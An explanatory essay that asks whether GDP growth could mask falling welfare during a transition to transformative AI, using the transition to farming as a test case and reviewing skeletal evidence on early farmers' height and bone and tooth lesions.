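# Can economic growth hide falling welfare during a transition to transformative AI?

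## What growth counts and how welfare can fall behind it

Economic growth is a rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, including their health, consumption, leisure, relationships and feelings. Over the last two centuries, output and welfare have mostly risen together. They may not have done so when people began to adopt farming, around 10,000 BCE. Farming fed far more people than foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering) had, but many skeletons suggest that early farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them.

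In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Holden Karnofsky cites estimates that world population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million by 7000 BCE. He guesses that life got worse for the average person over the transition to farming, because he finds more hierarchy, more slavery and probably more violence, with no clear early benefit to offset them. He says he could change his mind quickly. If the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy are right, health may have been improving slowly all along.

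The farming case comes up in discussions of AI partly because of how "transformative AI" is defined. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* defines the term as AI that changes the world at least about as much as farming or industry did. This definition compares only the size of the change and implies nothing about whether people gain or lose. The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that farming and industry both harmed the great majority of the people who lived through their arrival, and that AI could do the same. It acknowledges that these cases are a tiny sample, and that vaccines and modern sanitation helped people more or less at once.

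Economists have a narrower version of the worry. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Betsey Stevenson thinks GDP and profits could rise early in an AI transition while typical wages lag. The United Nations' High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP takes a similar view in *Counting What Counts* (2026), writing that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic".

### What the usual measures include

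Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a period. BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives two routes to the same total. One adds up spending on final products:

GDP = household consumption + private investment + government spending + exports − imports

One way to calculate GDP is to add up the value that each producer contributes. If a farmer sells grain to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the bread for $5, GDP is $5 (the farmer's $2 plus the baker's $3), not $7. Real GDP adjusts for price changes, so that inflation does not look like growth. GDP per person divides the total by the population, so it is a mean.

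GDP leaves out a lot of useful activity. BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* explains that the US figures exclude cooking, cleaning and looking after one's own children because these do not pass through a market. The boundary is a little arbitrary. Nicholas Oulton (2019), in *GDP is a measure of output, not welfare*, points out that statisticians include the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, but leave out the housework done in the same homes. The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international rules, also excludes many benefits that people get from the environment and from their connections with each other.

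The people who built the national accounts knew that national income doesn't measure welfare. Simon Kuznets, who drew up early US national income figures, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in International Panel on Social Progress [IPSP], 2026). In *Measuring Economic Welfare*, Peter van de Ven (2018) cites the 2008 edition of the accounting rules, which "makes no claim" that GDP measures welfare. He thinks GDP measures economic activity fairly well, and that problems start when people read it as a measure of something else.

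Median income is closer to what the typical person earns or receives. It is the income of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked from poorest to richest. It will not show a disaster among the poorest tenth, and like GDP, it omits anything that has no price.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital. Workers' total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. For example, if national income rises from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 75. The labour share also doesn't show how that pay is divided among workers, or how many of them also own shares or houses.

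Discussions of AI also use capability metrics, which measure what AI systems can do, such as their score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) or the cost of reaching that score. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that economic value comes from meeting people's needs and not from what a technology can do. In one of her examples, the labour time needed to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light fell from three hours to under half a second between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries. Electricity generation is still only about 2% of British GDP. So an enormous gain in capability can have only a small effect on the national accounts, and neither capability metrics nor GDP measure human outcomes such as health or loneliness.

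### What would count as a fall in welfare

Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) classes wealth as an instrumental good, valuable only for what it leads to. Philosophers disagree about what is ultimately good for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides their answers into three families, a scheme that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

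To see the differences, suppose AI takes over a translator's work. A generous payment replaces her salary, and she spends pleasant days talking to an AI companion while her old friendships lapse.

- **Felt happiness.** On this account, which philosophers call hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. If her days feel as good as they used to, she has lost nothing.
- **Satisfied preferences.** Welfare is getting what one wants. If she wanted to live by her own skill and keep her friends, she is worse off, however pleasant the days are. Economists mostly work with some version of this account. They infer what people want from what people choose, and a higher income lets people choose more.
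- **A list of goods.** Some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The lost friendships count against her even if she never misses them.

Marks of disease on a skeleton are direct evidence of a loss of welfare if health is on the list. On the other two accounts, they are evidence of a loss only to the extent that the illness hurt or kept people from getting what they wanted. Even if health is on the list, other things can be too, so a sicker population could in principle be better off overall.

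Surveys have the same problem, and the choice of question can even reverse the ranking of countries. Stevenson finds a correlation of roughly 0.8 between a country's average life satisfaction (how people rate their life as a whole) and the logarithm of its GDP per person. But when pollsters in 132 countries asked whether people's lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor countries said yes more often. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analysed those answers and found that the pattern disappears once they account for how religious people are. Higher income alone therefore seems to do little for people's sense of meaning, though the data don't show that growth destroys it.

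There is also some dispute about what a life satisfaction score measures. Stevenson groups it with pleasure. The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* argues that it belongs with desires, because people rate their lives against what they want from them. That seems right for at least some answers, because someone can have a miserable week and still rate her life eight out of ten.

### Three ways for output and welfare to come apart

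A divergence here means a period when total output rises while the typical person's welfare falls. It can happen in at least three ways.

**More people share the output.** Suppose 100 people each have 10 units of goods a year, and some generations later 300 people each have 7. Total output has risen 110%, from 1,000 to 2,100 units, but each person has 30% less. Anyone looking only at total GDP would miss this decline, which GDP per person would show immediately. This is the usual account of early farming, in which population growth uses up the extra food.

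Whether the later society is worse is a harder question than whether its typical member is worse off. The 300 may all be glad to be alive, and 200 of them would not otherwise have existed. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, a reply to the writer Jared Diamond, argues that only the dense populations of farming societies could supply enough thinking people to give humanity a chance of escaping poverty later. These points bear on whether farming was worth it in the end, but they don't change how the average early farmer lived.

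**The gains go to a few.** Suppose nine people have an income of 10 each and a tenth has 30. Later the nine have 9 each and the tenth has 79. Total income has risen by 33%, from 120 to 160, and so has the mean, from 12 to 16, but the median has fallen by 10%, from 10 to 9. GDP per person also doesn't show this drop, because it is a mean.

The effect on average welfare depends on how much extra income improves a rich person's well-being. Stevenson reports that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income brings about the same improvement. If this holds for the ten people, the rich person's gain slightly more than offsets the losses of the other nine. Average well-being rises only as much as it would if everyone's income had grown by 0.2%, despite growth of 33%, and nine of the ten people are worse off.

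Stevenson thinks AI is prone to this pattern. A company can serve more customers with one model at almost no extra cost, so a few firms may capture most of the value before typical wages rise. Household income also depends on what happens after production. Van de Ven lists three possible causes of a gap between GDP and household income: the share of output that goes to employees and the self-employed, taxes and benefits, and (less often) consumer prices moving differently from prices in the economy as a whole.

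Such gaps are common in ordinary statistics. In 2015 multinational companies shifted activities into Ireland, which increased Irish GDP without a matching rise in household incomes. In the United Kingdom, GDP growth outpaced growth in real household disposable income (income after taxes and benefits) by 6.7% between early 2010 and the OECD's comparison of May 2018. The gap can also favour households. When output dropped in the financial crisis of 2008, household incomes in many countries held up for the first few years, mainly because of government support. A fall in workers' share of output therefore need not lower their living standards if the state makes up the difference.

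**Unpriced goods can decline.** People can have more to spend and still lose health, free time or companionship. For example, a woman chooses to work 40 hours a week at 20 an hour, earning 800. When her hourly pay drops to 18, she works 50 hours and earns 900. Her income has risen by 12.5%, and if her output has risen with it, so has her contribution to GDP. But she is worse off by her own preferences, because she could have worked 50 hours for 1,000 at the old rate and chose to keep the ten hours free. If this happened to everyone, even median income would rise, and the loss would show up only in data on hours worked.

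Companionship is harder to value than time, though its value may be large. Stevenson cites survey data in which Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, with most of the decline coming before the pandemic. She argues that if growth comes with isolation, loneliness could reduce welfare by more than the extra income raises it. The data don't establish this effect, because the declines in friendship and in American happiness over the same years could have other causes.

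Some growth of this kind comes only from relabelling unpaid work as paid work. When a parent takes a job and pays someone else to mind the children, GDP rises by both the parent's wage and the childminder's fee, although the children receive about as much care as before. The family may well prefer the new arrangement, but the rise in GDP still overstates its gain.

### The opposite error

GDP can also understate welfare. The UN panel notes that a growing share of economic activity consists of free digital services, which statistics based on market transactions capture poorly. New products are also hard to account for because they have no earlier price to compare with. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to avoid such problems by working from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. They estimate that Americans' lifetime welfare may have risen more than fivefold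 since 1940, whereas conventional methods show it roughly doubling. The estimate is fragile, because with an interest rate four percentage points higher, the same method shows welfare falling by more than half.

There is also good reason to expect growth to generally improve welfare. The UN panel, which wants governments to look well beyond GDP, acknowledges that rising output has paid for hospitals and schools and has contributed indirectly to longer lives and fewer infant deaths. In every country Stevenson examines, richer people are happier than poorer people. Anyone who claims that a particular period of growth left people worse off is therefore claiming an exception and has to show what went wrong.

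### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to farming, industrial England, the modern United States and an economy run largely by AI: what rose, what fell, for whom, by what mechanism, for how long, and which measure would have shown it.

The reason welfare falls behind growth determines which statistics can reveal it. GDP per person is enough to show when a growing population absorbs the gains, but not when the gains go to a few people. Duration matters partly because a pause that looks short in a chart of economic history can last a person's whole working life. By Stevenson's account, the median person born as British industry took off finished working before the new technology had done anything for people like them. It also matters whether anyone had the measure of welfare at the time. Archaeologists can now estimate the height of early farmers from their bones, but the farmers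 had no such records to compare themselves with their ancestors.

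## The height of early farmers

Early farmers left no records of how often they fell ill or went hungry, so researchers judge their health from their skeletons, often starting with height. A child who eats too little or keeps fighting infections has less energy for growing. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) explain in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* that hunger and infection are especially damaging together. A child whose conditions improve can catch up by growing faster or for longer, but any shortfall left when the long bones stop growing is permanent. Adult height is therefore evidence about health in childhood but not afterwards, and it may show no sign of a short period of hunger or illness.

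To estimate height, researchers usually measure the thigh bone and put its length into an equation:

height = a + b × bone length

Researchers get a and b from a reference group whose bodies had similar proportions. The choice of equation affects the estimate. At Vlasac, a forager site in Serbia, an older equation gives the men an average height of 176.6 cm, somewhat taller than the estimate from the equation that Macintosh and her co-authors prefer. Height is harder to estimate when bones are broken. In *Estimating the Stature of an Ancient North Andean Population*, Anzellini and Toyne (2026) tried to estimate it from the widths of leg bones, using 28 adults from Kuelap in Peru. Just over half of their thirty equations had a standard error below 4 cm.

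An error of 4 cm is about as large as the fall in height that researchers are looking for. It mostly averages out over a large sample, but not if an equation fits foragers' proportions better than farmers'. That is a real possibility because proportions changed over time. Macintosh and colleagues found that early farming women had shorter shins relative to their thighs than Bronze Age women.

### From 21 societies to a worldwide pattern

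In 1984 M. N. Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, which covered 21 societies that had taken up farming. Health declined in 19 of them. Until then, researchers had usually explained the population growth that followed farming by saying that farmers were healthier. According to Emory University's *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (2011), the book was controversial at first, but specialists in ancient skeletons soon accepted the link between farming and poorer health.

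*Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the studies of height published since the book. Most of them found that people became shorter as they relied more on farming, in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and both Americas. The review's proposed causes include seasonal hunger, dependence on a single crop that lacked essential nutrients, crop disease, social inequality and infections that spread more easily in denser settlements. Mummert said in the Emory University release that crops may only have supplemented a diet of seafood on some North American coasts, so settling in one place could have made people shorter even if farming did not.

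A count of studies shows the direction of a change but not its size, and some local falls in height were very large. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found the first farmers of western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them. But most of this research compared one group of skeletons with a later group and attributed the difference to living conditions. That inference is valid only if the two groups had the same genes for height.

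### Newcomers with different genes

In many modern populations, inherited differences account for about 80% of the variation in height among people living in broadly similar conditions. Food and disease could still have a large effect on a population's average height. Macintosh and colleagues point out that when families move from poor to rich countries, large differences in height can appear within one generation.

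In Europe, though, the population also changed. Farmers from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, brought their crops and animals with them and had children with local foragers. According to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, the resulting population had about 80% farmer ancestry and 20% forager ancestry. (The Neolithic is the first period of farming, and the Mesolithic is the last period of foraging before it.) If the newcomers were genetically shorter, average height would have fallen when they arrived even if every child ate as well as before. Researchers could not separate the effects of genes and diet until they could read ancient DNA, as *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe* (Cox, Ruff and colleagues, 2019) explains.

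Early results made the genetic explanation look strong. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European foragers were genetically tall and that predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. But such predictions depend on modern studies that link genetic variants to height, and those studies can be biased. If northern Europeans are taller partly because of how they live, any variant that is more common in the north will appear to increase height, even if it has no effect. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* shows that the predicted height differences between ancient European populations are much smaller when calculated from data less affected by this problem.

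### Bones and DNA from the same people

Marciniak and colleagues studied 167 prehistoric Europeans, 67 women and 100 men, for whom they had both DNA and a height estimated from the long bones. Before any adjustment for genetics, Neolithic people were about 4 cm shorter than earlier people. Neolithic women averaged 151.0 cm, compared with 157.3 cm before farming, and men averaged 164.5 cm, compared with 168.6 cm.

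They then gave each person a polygenic height score. Modern studies estimate how much taller people tend to be for each copy they carry of a particular genetic variant. The score adds up these small effects over all the variants that can be read in the ancient DNA:

score = sum over variants of (effect per copy × number of copies)

Next, they fitted a line through the whole sample to predict actual height from score, allowing for sex. Someone 3 cm below the line was 3 cm shorter than prehistoric people of the same sex with similar scores tended to be. The line doesn't show how tall that person would have been with plenty of food.

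Neolithic people were on average 1.87 cm below the line and earlier people 1.96 cm above it, a gap of 3.82 cm (the averages are rounded). The P value was 0.040, so if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Because the score might miss some genetic differences between populations, the researchers repeated the analysis after adding four numbers that summarise each person's overall ancestry.

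| Neolithic people compared with | Gap using the height score | Gap after adding ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier people | 3.82 cm shorter (P = 0.040) | 2.82 cm shorter (P = 0.12) |
| Later people | 2.21 cm shorter (P = 0.068) | 0.38 cm shorter (P = 0.74) |

The first row is weaker evidence than it may look, because the comparison with foragers depends on 23 people who lived at various times over more than 30,000 years. Of these, 8 are from the Upper Palaeolithic (the period before the Mesolithic) and 15 are from the Mesolithic. The rest of the sample includes 46 people from the Neolithic, 60 from the Copper Age, 31 from the Bronze Age and 7 from the Iron Age. Given how much heights vary within each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.82 cm gap runs from roughly 0.2 cm to 7.4 cm. With ancestry added, the interval includes zero.

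The score also predicts individual height poorly. It explains just under 8% of the variation in height in the sample, and only 14.2% when combined with the ancestry numbers. Any genetic difference that the score misses becomes part of the gap and looks like poor nutrition. For example, herders from the steppe, who spread into Europe around 4,000 to 5,000 years ago, may have brought genes for tallness that the score doesn't fully capture. This could be why the recovery after the Neolithic almost disappears in the second row.

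The ancestry adjustment, however, probably removes too much. Marciniak and colleagues note that it partly counts the same genes twice. Farming and farmer ancestry also arrived in Europe together, so adjusting for ancestry can take out some of the effect of farming itself. The true gap could easily lie between the two estimates, but 167 people are too few to settle it. In Penn State's *First European farmers' heights did not meet expectations*, Marciniak called the work "a snapshot of something that is very dynamic" and asked for larger datasets.

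The team also looked for marks of childhood stress on skulls and teeth. Relative to their expected heights, people with at least one mark were only 0.9 cm shorter than people with none, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.555). If height and these marks both measure childhood health, they seem to measure different parts of it.

### Larger samples

Larger studies have mostly found a smaller fall. Cox and colleagues compared 1,159 skeletons with DNA from 1,071 people, mostly not the same individuals. Average height and average genetic score for height were similar in Mesolithic and Neolithic Europe.

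In November 2025, some of the same researchers published a study of 659 people from western Eurasia, using both thigh bone measurements and DNA. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) conclude that Neolithic people were "only modestly shorter" than Mesolithic people and that the difference was at least partly genetic. In *Human evolution*, a commentary on the study, Rubio Araúna (2025) goes further and attributes the fall mainly to changes in ancestry. The study has nearly four times as many people as Marciniak's, so it deserves more weight as evidence of average height across the region. But its genetic scores explain at most 10% of the variation, so it can't rule out a sizeable effect of living conditions either.

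Comparing women and men avoids much of this problem. Sisters and brothers inherit their height genes from the same parents, so a change in ancestry should affect both sexes about equally. Scimex's *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people* describes a study by Samantha Cox and colleagues of 1,535 Neolithic people from four parts of Europe. In north central Europe, women were short even though their genetic scores were the same as men's. Both sexes showed signs of hard conditions, which suggests that how people treated girls, or how much they fed them, made the effect on women's height worse.

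This is good evidence that living conditions kept some early farmers short, but it isn't evidence that foragers had treated girls better. In the skeletons that Macintosh and colleagues measured, men were 8.7% taller than women among foragers and 7.5% taller among early farmers, so the gap between the sexes was, if anything, a little wider before farming.

### Where and when people became shorter

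Most of these studies cover only Europe and sort people into periods such as "Mesolithic" and "Neolithic". *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,507 people from 366 sites in seven regions, not all of them in Europe. It arranges their estimated heights by date, which makes it possible to see whether people were already getting shorter before farming began. The trends differ a great deal between regions.

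| Region | How farming began | What happened to height |
|---|---|---|
| Levant (the eastern Mediterranean) | Locally, over thousands of years | Men became shorter from 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then little change until 3,000 years ago; women changed little |
| China | Locally, over thousands of years | Little change, except that women became shorter after 3,000 years ago |
| Southern Europe | Quickly, 8,000 to 7,500 years ago | Fell from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then little change |
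| Central Europe | Mainly through migration from the Balkans | Rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, most clearly among men |
| Northern Europe | Late, with much herding | Rose from 7,000 years ago |
| Nile Valley | With crops and animals from the Levant, about 7,500 years ago | No clear trend |
| South Asia | With crops from several regions | Fell over roughly the last 10,000 years |

In the combined data from all regions, average height was falling long before most people farmed. It reached its lowest point between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago and then recovered. The combined figures are somewhat misleading because the oldest skeletons come mostly from Europe and south-west Asia. But the regional results also don't show a simple pattern of people getting shorter when farming arrived.

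Stock and colleagues suggest that the speed of the change to farming mattered. In the Levant and China, people domesticated local species and kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years, so they had other food if a harvest failed. However, men in the Levant kept getting shorter until about 9,000 years ago, when farming was well under way, so early farming could have contributed to the last part of the fall in height.

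The same difficulty comes up in Italy and the islands around it. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, estimated the heights of 361 people from the last 30,000 years. Height declined gradually for most of that time. It began to fall faster about 9,000 years ago, farming reached the region about 8,100 years ago, and height was lowest about 6,500 years ago. Part of the fall came before farming, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to farming based on a simple before-and-after comparison. Farming could still explain why the fall continued for another 1,600 years.

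The studies disagree most openly about central Europe. Stock's team found people getting taller from 8,000 years ago, but Macintosh and colleagues, who include Stock, found a large fall in height. They measured 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe, dating from about 7100 BCE to 850 CE. Men averaged 171.2 cm among foragers and 163.4 cm among early farmers, while women averaged 157.5 cm among foragers and 152.0 cm among early farmers.

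The choice of foragers probably explains much of the disagreement. All the foragers in the Macintosh study came from two fishing settlements by the Danube in Serbia, where people had plenty of fish, lived in one place for much of the year and were unusually tall. Most of the farmers lived far to the north and west. Macintosh and her co-authors acknowledge that these foragers weren't typical, but note that a comparison using foragers from several parts of Europe also found a similar fall. It's reasonable to think that some early farmers in central Europe were shorter than foragers, but not that farming made the average man there 8 cm shorter.

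Women at the Serbian settlement of Lepenski Vir, where people had clear contact with farmers, were significantly shorter than women at Vlasac, three kilometres away. Contact with farming is one possible reason, but the sample includes only 27 women from the two sites.

### Milk and the growth of northern Europeans

Northern Europe is the clearest exception to the idea that farming made people shorter. Stock and colleagues think milk may explain it. Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, during childhood, but in some populations a genetic variant lets people keep it, a trait called lactase persistence. Imported crops grew poorly in the north, so herding mattered more there, and the variant became common.

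*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Wells, Pomeroy and Stock, 2021) describes how the ability to digest fresh milk could have affected growth. A cow can give 400 to 600 kg of milk for each calf she bears, which over a year may supply much more energy than eating her would. Milk also provides calcium and a growth hormone, IGF-I, that may help bones grow. Making cheese or yoghurt removes much of the lactose but also breaks down the hormone. Children who could drink fresh milk after weaning may therefore have had an advantage over those who could eat only cheese. Wells, Pomeroy and Stock also offer their own hypothesis that milk helped girls grow a wider pelvis, making childbirth safer, which would explain why the genetic variant for lactase persistence spread so fast.

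The timing doesn't fit very well. In northern Europe the variant spread between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, and most strongly after 3,000 years ago. But people were already getting taller 8,000 years ago in central Europe and 7,000 years ago in the north. In the Baltic region, farming wasn't widespread until about 4,000 years ago. Milk could have helped before the variant was common, since very young children can digest lactose, but it is unlikely to explain the earliest increases in height. Tall migrants from the steppe could account for some of the later increases. Britain also fits the hypothesis poorly, because height there changed little.

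Stock and colleagues call their support for the hypothesis preliminary, but Western University's press release, *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023), presents milk as the cause.

Two years later, Micó Pérez and colleagues found better evidence. Ancient people with the variant were taller by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 1.3 cm if heights varied as much as they did in Marciniak's sample. The variant has no link with height today, which makes sense if it helped mainly where food was short, because a modern child who can't drink milk has plenty of other things to eat. But 1.3 cm is too small to explain all the growth in the north.

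### How large the fall was and how long it lasted

Farming did not make people shorter everywhere. The evidence for a fall in height is best in southern Europe and in parts of central and south-east Europe, where farming arrived quickly from elsewhere. Averaged over Europe, the fall was probably less than 4 cm, and some of that was genetic. The part due to worse conditions in childhood could be 1 or 2 cm, or close to nothing. Some communities could have lost much more than the average, and the short women of north central Europe are the most convincing example.

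Even with a gap of 3.82 cm, the two groups would overlap a lot. Given the variation that Marciniak and colleagues found, about three in ten Neolithic people would have been taller, relative to their genetic scores, than the average forager.

Where average height fell, it took a very long time to recover. In the Macintosh sample, women's average height rose to 154.4 cm in the Bronze Age, fell to 152.8 cm in the Iron Age and passed the foragers' average only in the 9th century CE, about 6,000 years after farming began there. Men's average height was 166.6 cm by the same date and never passed the foragers' average in this sample. The exact dates are uncertain, because all the medieval skeletons come from one cemetery in Austria and the forager average is unusually high, but the order of magnitude is probably right. In the central Mediterranean, too, recovery did not begin until more than 1,500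 years after farming arrived.

Height can also overstate how healthy a population was. Vercellotti, Piperata and colleagues (2014) warn that a population may look tall because its frailest children died before they grew up.

### Less growth, more children

So far the argument has depended on short adults having had hungry or sickly childhoods. Some of the same researchers now offer another explanation, based on life history theory, a branch of biology that studies how the body divides its limited energy between growth, repair, defence against disease and reproduction. If farmers used more of that energy to have children, they would have had less for growth, and could have been shorter without eating any worse.

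Parkinson and colleagues find some support for this in the central Mediterranean. Population grew quickly once farming arrived, judging by the number of dated sites. They also compared nitrogen in the bones of 1,986 people, a rough measure of how much animal protein people ate, and found no significant change as farming began. So people in this region became shorter without any obvious change in diet. But this method can't show whether children got enough food overall, or enough vitamins.

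Whether the fall in height was bad for people depends on what their bodies used the energy for instead of growth, since being 3 cm shorter does not in itself make anyone worse off. If girls matured earlier and stopped growing sooner, their height alone is not evidence that they suffered. But Parkinson's team also suggests that children may have used the energy to fight infections, which were more common in crowded settlements. In that case, short height still means that children were ill more often, and the older interpretation is largely right.

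The reproductive version doesn't easily explain why men were shorter too. Pregnancy and breastfeeding use a lot of energy, but only in women, and they can reduce a woman's height only if they happen before she finishes growing. Earlier puberty in both sexes could explain the men's shorter height, but average heights can't show when people matured.

The timing also fits poorly with a simple trade-off between growth and births. The number of dated sites in the central Mediterranean peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for about a thousand years. People were shortest near the end of that decline, when heights should have recovered somewhat under such a trade-off. However, the height curve is heavily smoothed, so the true low point could have come earlier.

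In 2026, Parkinson extended the life history argument to Europe's first farmers more widely. A reply that October, *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe* (Uzoigwe, 2026), proposed a shortage of vitamin D instead. Children need vitamin D for their bones to grow, foragers got more of it from food, and the dark skin of many early Europeans made less of it from sunlight. Parkinson's finding that shrinkage was greatest in southern Europe, where there is most sun, seems to contradict this. Uzoigwe answers that smaller bodies have more skin for their volume, which would be an advantage where there was enough sun to use it, while the cold favoured larger bodies in the north. He has no new measurements to support this, but suggests testing it by comparing Parkinson's data with the strength of ultraviolet light at each latitude.

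## Bone and tooth lesions, and whether they mean worse health

Lesions, the marks that illness or hunger leaves on bones and teeth, can be more specific than height, which sums up a whole childhood in one number. Some show roughly how old a child was when they fell ill or went hungry, and others show whether a person was still ill at death. Cohen and Armelagos relied heavily on lesions when they concluded in 1984 that farming had damaged health. In 1992, other researchers argued that the same lesions could be a sign of better health.

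### How the lesions form

Enamel hypoplasia is a groove of thin enamel across a tooth. Illness or hunger in childhood can cause it by interrupting the enamel's growth. Because enamel never grows back, adults keep the groove until they lose the tooth or wear it down. Enamel grows in layers, so the distance from the groove to the base of the crown shows roughly when the groove formed. Ash, Francken and colleagues (2016), in *Regional differences in health, diet and weaning patterns*, measured these distances at five early farming cemeteries and found that the grooves formed at average ages between 2.9 and 3.9 years. Farmers in the region seem to have weaned their children after two or three years. Weaning can be dangerous if the new food is poor or mixed with dirty water, but a direct link between weaning and the grooves remains unproven.

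Two other lesions are clusters of small holes in the skull, usually a millimetre or less across. Cribra orbitalia affects the roofs of the eye sockets, and porotic hyperostosis affects the vault of the skull, where the spongy bone inside has expanded. In the mid-20th century, researchers blamed both on severe anaemia in infancy, because bone marrow makes red blood cells and expands when the body runs short of them. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, list infections, poor nutrition and injury among the known or suspected causes. The holes form mostly in the first ten years of life, so those in an adult skull usually date from childhood and have partly healed.

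Bone can also grow a new layer on its surface, most often on the shin. Researchers usually attribute this new bone to infection, though it has no single cause. Schwalenberg (2020), in *Frailty in the Lower Illinois River Valley*, notes that researchers have no standard way to record it, which makes their figures hard to compare with one another.

Tooth decay is the best understood of these lesions. As *Oral health in transition* explains, bacteria in plaque ferment carbohydrates into acids that dissolve the tooth. People who live on starchy crops therefore tend to have more decay. Decay can be very painful, but it isn't good evidence about the health of the rest of the body. It also becomes more common with age, so a population can have worse teeth because its members live longer.

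### Rates before and after farming

One of the clearest increases comes from Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up maize farming between 950 and 1300 CE. Goodman (1989) reviewed studies of the teeth of 111 adults, which found enamel defects in 45% of those who lived there before farming and 80% of the farmers. The people of Dickson Mounds were also coming under the influence of Cahokia, a much larger settlement about 180 km to the south, so maize wasn't the only change.

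There was a similar increase along the Nile. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites research in which the frequency of enamel defects rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began. Another researcher found about 70% in Upper Egypt between 5000 and 3000 BCE, 60% in central Egypt around 2000 BCE and 40% in Nubia a few centuries later. Because these three figures come from different places, they may only show that some places were healthier than others, rather than a recovery over thousands of years.

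More infection among farmers would make biological sense. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports that many serious human diseases came from other species, and that domestication and farmland helped some of them spread. It also reports more signs of disease in Neolithic skeletons from the Levant than in those of earlier foragers.

Ash and colleagues studied 511 skeletons of central Europe's first farmers. Their way of life began in western Hungary around 5500 BCE and reached the Rhine within two or three centuries. This table lists the cemeteries from west to east.

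| Cemetery | Teeth with enamel defects | Skulls with porotic hyperostosis | Skulls with cribra orbitalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwetzingen, Germany | 12% | 49% | 54% |
| Stuttgart-Mühlhausen, Germany | 13% | 80% | 48% |
| Vedrovice, Czech Republic | 12% | 21% | 16% |
| Nitra, Slovakia | 17% | 59% | 33% |
| Polgár, Hungary | 13% | 47% | 25% |

These figures can't show whether farming made health worse, because the study has no foragers to compare with the farmers. The enamel figures look much lower than those from Dickson Mounds partly because they count teeth rather than people. Someone with defects on two of the twelve front teeth counts as one affected person in Goodman's figures, but as only two affected teeth out of twelve in these.

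The table does show how much conditions could vary among farmers with similar ancestry, crops and pottery. Porotic hyperostosis was almost four times as common at Stuttgart-Mühlhausen as at Vedrovice. Ash and colleagues suggest that crops failed more often in the west and that people there ate less animal protein. The protein explanation is doubtful, though, because nitrogen in the bones suggests that people at Vedrovice also ate little animal protein, and they had the fewest skull lesions of all.

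Some early farmers had few lesions or only mild ones. *Food and social complexity at Çayönü Tepesi, southeastern Anatolia* reports that only 4% of permanent teeth at Çayönü, in south-eastern Turkey, had enamel defects and fewer than 5% had decay. The people there had other dental problems, including many abscesses, probably because grit in their food wore down their teeth. At Çatalhöyük, a large farming settlement further west, *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* found that enamel defects were less severe than among Upper Palaeolithic foragers. Some of the defects were deep grooves, but the study measured their severity relative to the normal growth lines in the same teeth, which were also deep.

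Some foragers also had tooth decay. *Dental Calculus Reveals Unique Insights into Food Items, Cooking and Plant Processing* mentions unexpectedly high rates at Taforalt, a Late Palaeolithic site in Morocco, which researchers attribute to starchy wild foods. Lesions often increase with farming, but Moes and Blatt write in *Linear Enamel Hypoplasia in Permanent Dentition of Children* that "this trend is not universal".

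### The osteological paradox

A clear increase in lesions doesn't prove that people became less healthy. Wood, Milner and colleagues (1992) argued in *The Osteological Paradox* that the skeletal evidence is compatible with either better or worse health after people began farming. They identified three problems with inferring health from skeletons.

People differ in how easily they fall ill and die, and much of this difference leaves no trace on the skeleton. Researchers call this hidden heterogeneity in frailty. A lesion takes time to form, so an illness can leave one only in people who survive it for a while. A skeleton without lesions could belong to someone who was never ill or to someone who died within days of falling ill.

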